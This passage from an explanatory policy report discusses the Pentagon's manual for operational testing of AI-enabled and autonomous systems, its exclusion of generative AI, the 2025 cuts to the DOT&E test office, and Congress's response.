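*DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including classified ones, however the Pentagon buys them. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. Programs on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation need the Director's approval to depart from the manual. The manual's rules and procedures don't mention IDA.

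Some of the most specific rules concern data. For the mine-clearing robot, they would require four sets of recordings. The developers would train the detector on the first set and use the second to adjust the training. They would share the third with the testers, so that both could measure the trained detector in the same way. The testers would keep the fourth to themselves. It could not share any recordings with the other three, and it would have to include conditions unlike those in training, such as wet clay if the developers had trained the detector only in sand.

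This avoids one problem with the roadmap's secret measures, which developers might fail without having seen them. The manual requires the test strategy to include metrics such as accuracy, precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of mines found), so developers can know how testers will calculate the score without knowing which recordings they will use. If testers used the same hidden recordings every time, developers could still learn something about them from their scores, but the manual calls for the collection to grow.

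The manual also covers developers who won't let testers see how a system works. The program manager must make available to the test team the training data, the trained models and the necessary data rights. Testers also advise on contract terms that would give them access to the model's parameters and the training method. Access is a weaker requirement than the ownership IDA's researchers had in mind, but it would let testers look for misleading patterns in the training data. Managers of older programs may have to renegotiate contracts that don't provide this access.

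Test plans must specify when and how often developers train the model, whether any training happens during the test, and which regression tests will follow. The program manager has to decide what would trigger new operational testing after fielding, and testers have to make timely detection of drift possible. These requirements fit IDA's proposals for batch retraining. IDA's researchers wanted the Pentagon to avoid systems that learn during operations, but the manual goes further than they advised by instructing testers to characterize emergent behavior as a system learns and changes.

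Testers have to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was designed for, and whether they recognize unexpected behavior in time. The manual also lists users' confidence in the system as something to evaluate, but it doesn't prescribe TOAST or any other questionnaire.

The manual has no real counterpart to IDA's central proposal, that testers accredit a decision model. It has testers evaluate how well people can interpret the system's decisions, and it calls for a rationale for performance "across the full space" of operations, but it doesn't specify what would make that rationale good enough. A program could offer good scores on thousands of hidden recordings as its rationale, even if the detector had responded to freshly dug soil in all of them.

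The manual also sets no minimum number of trials or level of confidence. This is reasonable, because a missile needs different evidence than software that labels a map. But one program might comply with 59 independent trials without a failure, and another with 299. The manual doesn't require graded autonomy either.

### The AI that the guidance leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples. It explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. DOT&E planned to add both once the test procedures had matured. So the manual fits a mine detector much better than an autonomous fighter that learned its tactics in simulated battles.

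The manual excludes generative AI, and the two guidebooks don't fill that gap. The February guidebook leaves emerging issues with generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to future releases. The September guidebook excludes decision aids that take no physical action. Neither the manual nor the September guidebook would therefore cover an agent that uses a language model to recommend supply routes.

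This matters for Agent Network, the command-and-control system that the Pentagon announced in June 2026 and promised to test rigorously. The Pentagon's general testing rules still apply when a system uses generative AI. Its testers could also follow parts of the manual voluntarily, such as by hiding some scenarios from the developers and monitoring the agents after fielding. But neither the manual nor the guidebooks contain a tested procedure for an agent with memory. The Pentagon's promise is hard to assess until it publishes what the tests will measure and what result would keep it from fielding the system.

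### The May 2025 order

DOT&E had been in charge of its new manual for less than six months when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganized the office. His order of May 27, 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited it to 30 civilian and 15 military positions, with only one civilian in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career officials. It gave contracting officers seven days to end all support from contractor personnel. DOT&E could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

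Published figures for the size of DOT&E before the cuts differ. Breaking Defense reported 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled (*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Military Times reported a total staff of 94, including military personnel (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). GAO's 2026 figures by area add up to 89 authorized civilian positions. That total may be lower than 126 because the figures have no separate row for two directorates that the reorganization abolished.

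| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment regained almost all its positions, but land warfare, which would presumably oversee a mine-clearing robot, had five of its 19 left. Staff told GAO they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

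The office also lost people who had worked on new testing methods. Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that one of the two abolished directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In 2023, that directorate's deputy director was one of the sponsors of the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's work on testing AI and systems that keep changing. DOT&E had planned to update its manual for generative AI but now has fewer specialists to do it.

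### What happened to IDA's support

The order stopped IDA's work for DOT&E, including managing the repository of test data. DOT&E's staff lost access to those data for about two months, according to GAO slides quoted in a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released. Some staff couldn't look up the earlier results while they were trying to take over programs from dismissed colleagues.

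IDA's support has since resumed, at least in part. In June 2026, GAO described IDA's Systems and Analyses Center as providing analytical support to DOT&E and the repository as still in use. This doesn't establish that IDA has as many people on the work as before. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository. That would protect testers from another contract stoppage, but the Pentagon would have to employ people who could maintain it.

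The order applied only to DOT&E, the office responsible for independent operational testing, so it didn't end IDA's separate support for the developmental-testing office. The developmental-testing office published the September guidebook on testing AI less than four months after the order, while DOT&E was shrinking.

### The case for the cuts and the answers to it

Hegseth said in his order that an internal review had found functions in DOT&E that were redundant, nonessential or not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. He claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Military Times quotes a broader argument he made in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

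This argument has some merit. If soldiers are clearing mines by hand, each month that testers hold back a useful robot prolongs the work and possibly leads to more deaths. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But the order gives no example of a weapon that DOT&E delayed, and it doesn't explain how the reviewers calculated the savings. Fielding a robot early also reduces the soldiers' risk only if the robot works, which the tests are supposed to establish.

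Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to the Pentagon's test office "reckless and damaging", according to Military Times. Former defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that weapons might reach troops faster but with less independent oversight. *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross warned in October that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk.

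In the August 2026 letter, members of the two armed services committees asked for the studies behind the order and the estimate of savings. Congress had already told DOT&E to report on the reorganization's effects within 60 days of an appropriations law, but the office hadn't done so by May 2026. Until the Pentagon releases an analysis, outsiders can't check the savings or the claim that the lost functions were redundant.

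The critics' evidence has limits too. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later, but some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a fault reaching troops undetected. The lack of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance, because GAO's concern was that faults would go undocumented, and an office with fewer experts is less likely to document them.

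This problem is especially likely to affect the rules for AI because applying them requires so much judgment. A reviewer has to decide whether the hidden recordings represent a real minefield and whether a rationale covers the full range of operations. A radar specialist may be able to check that the plan contains the recordings and the rationale, but not whether either is any good.

### What Congress has changed

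Congress responded in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Pentagon must now request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Until September 30, 2027, it also may not cut or transfer seven testing programs, including one on modernizing test methods, unless it sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. The Warren letter says the law also addresses resources for contracts with federally funded research centers, which would include IDA's. The letter's signatories argue that the Pentagon isn't meeting these requirements.

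None of these provisions requires testers to use IDA's methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two others that deal more directly with assessment. One provides for a Pentagon team and framework to assess AI models, and the other protects cyber assessment teams that support operational testing. The framework could eventually cover the generative systems that DOT&E's manual omits, but testing a model by itself would not show how it behaves with a particular memory, set of tools and group of users.

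Congress had not finished the next year's bill by early August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives passed its version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. That version has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose senior positions the reorganization had eliminated. The Congressional Research Service reported in *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) that a Senate vote to move toward debate on a separate version had failed on July 14.

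### Do programs use the methods?

The Pentagon has clearly adopted IDA's older statistical work, for example in the F-35's operational test, which DOT&E has described publicly. No comparable account for AI appears to be public. Such an account would name a program and describe, for example, how its testers obtained a decision model or used shadow decisions to widen a system's permissions.

A lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody uses the methods, because programs rarely publish their test plans and many of the relevant systems are classified. A program might also record its software's decisions without calling it cognitive instrumentation. Still, putting the methods in guidance is much easier than using them on a test range. A few people can write three pages on built-in recording in a few weeks, while adding it to a robot takes space, power, money and a contractor's cooperation.

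One obstacle is the timing of testers' involvement, because adding recording and negotiating access to training data are much cheaper before the design and contract are settled. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon require testers to contribute to the plans for buying a system, and the Pentagon agreed. In March 2026, it was still planning that change. According to the Warren letter, by August the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December report.

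Programs on the faster routes may also avoid close review. One such route, the *middle tier of acquisition*, lets the services develop and field equipment without some of the usual steps. Military Times reported that, as of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 programs on this route. The manual applies to AI systems on this route too, but DOT&E doesn't routinely review the plans of the other 95 or so programs. Staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid testing that the law requires for larger programs.

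In March 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that testers keep revising their metrics, because technical scores may not predict how a system performs in operations (CNAS 2025). This is in tension with Tate's wish for a fixed standard that lets testers compare results over several years. Testers could revise their metrics and still compare results if they kept the original recordings and applied each new metric to old trials.

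CNAS also wanted the Pentagon to adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Because nobody is aboard a drone, testers could accept more risk of losing it and run more trials. They would still have to protect people on the ground from a drone that chooses its own route.

Outsiders now have a harder time tracking adoption. DOT&E's annual reports describe the results of individual programs, and the law requires an unclassified version without distribution controls. By July 31, 2026, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from the office's website, according to Warren's letter asking the Pentagon to restore them. Readers can still learn what older programs did from copies held elsewhere, but if a program began using IDA's methods this year, there might be no public record of it.
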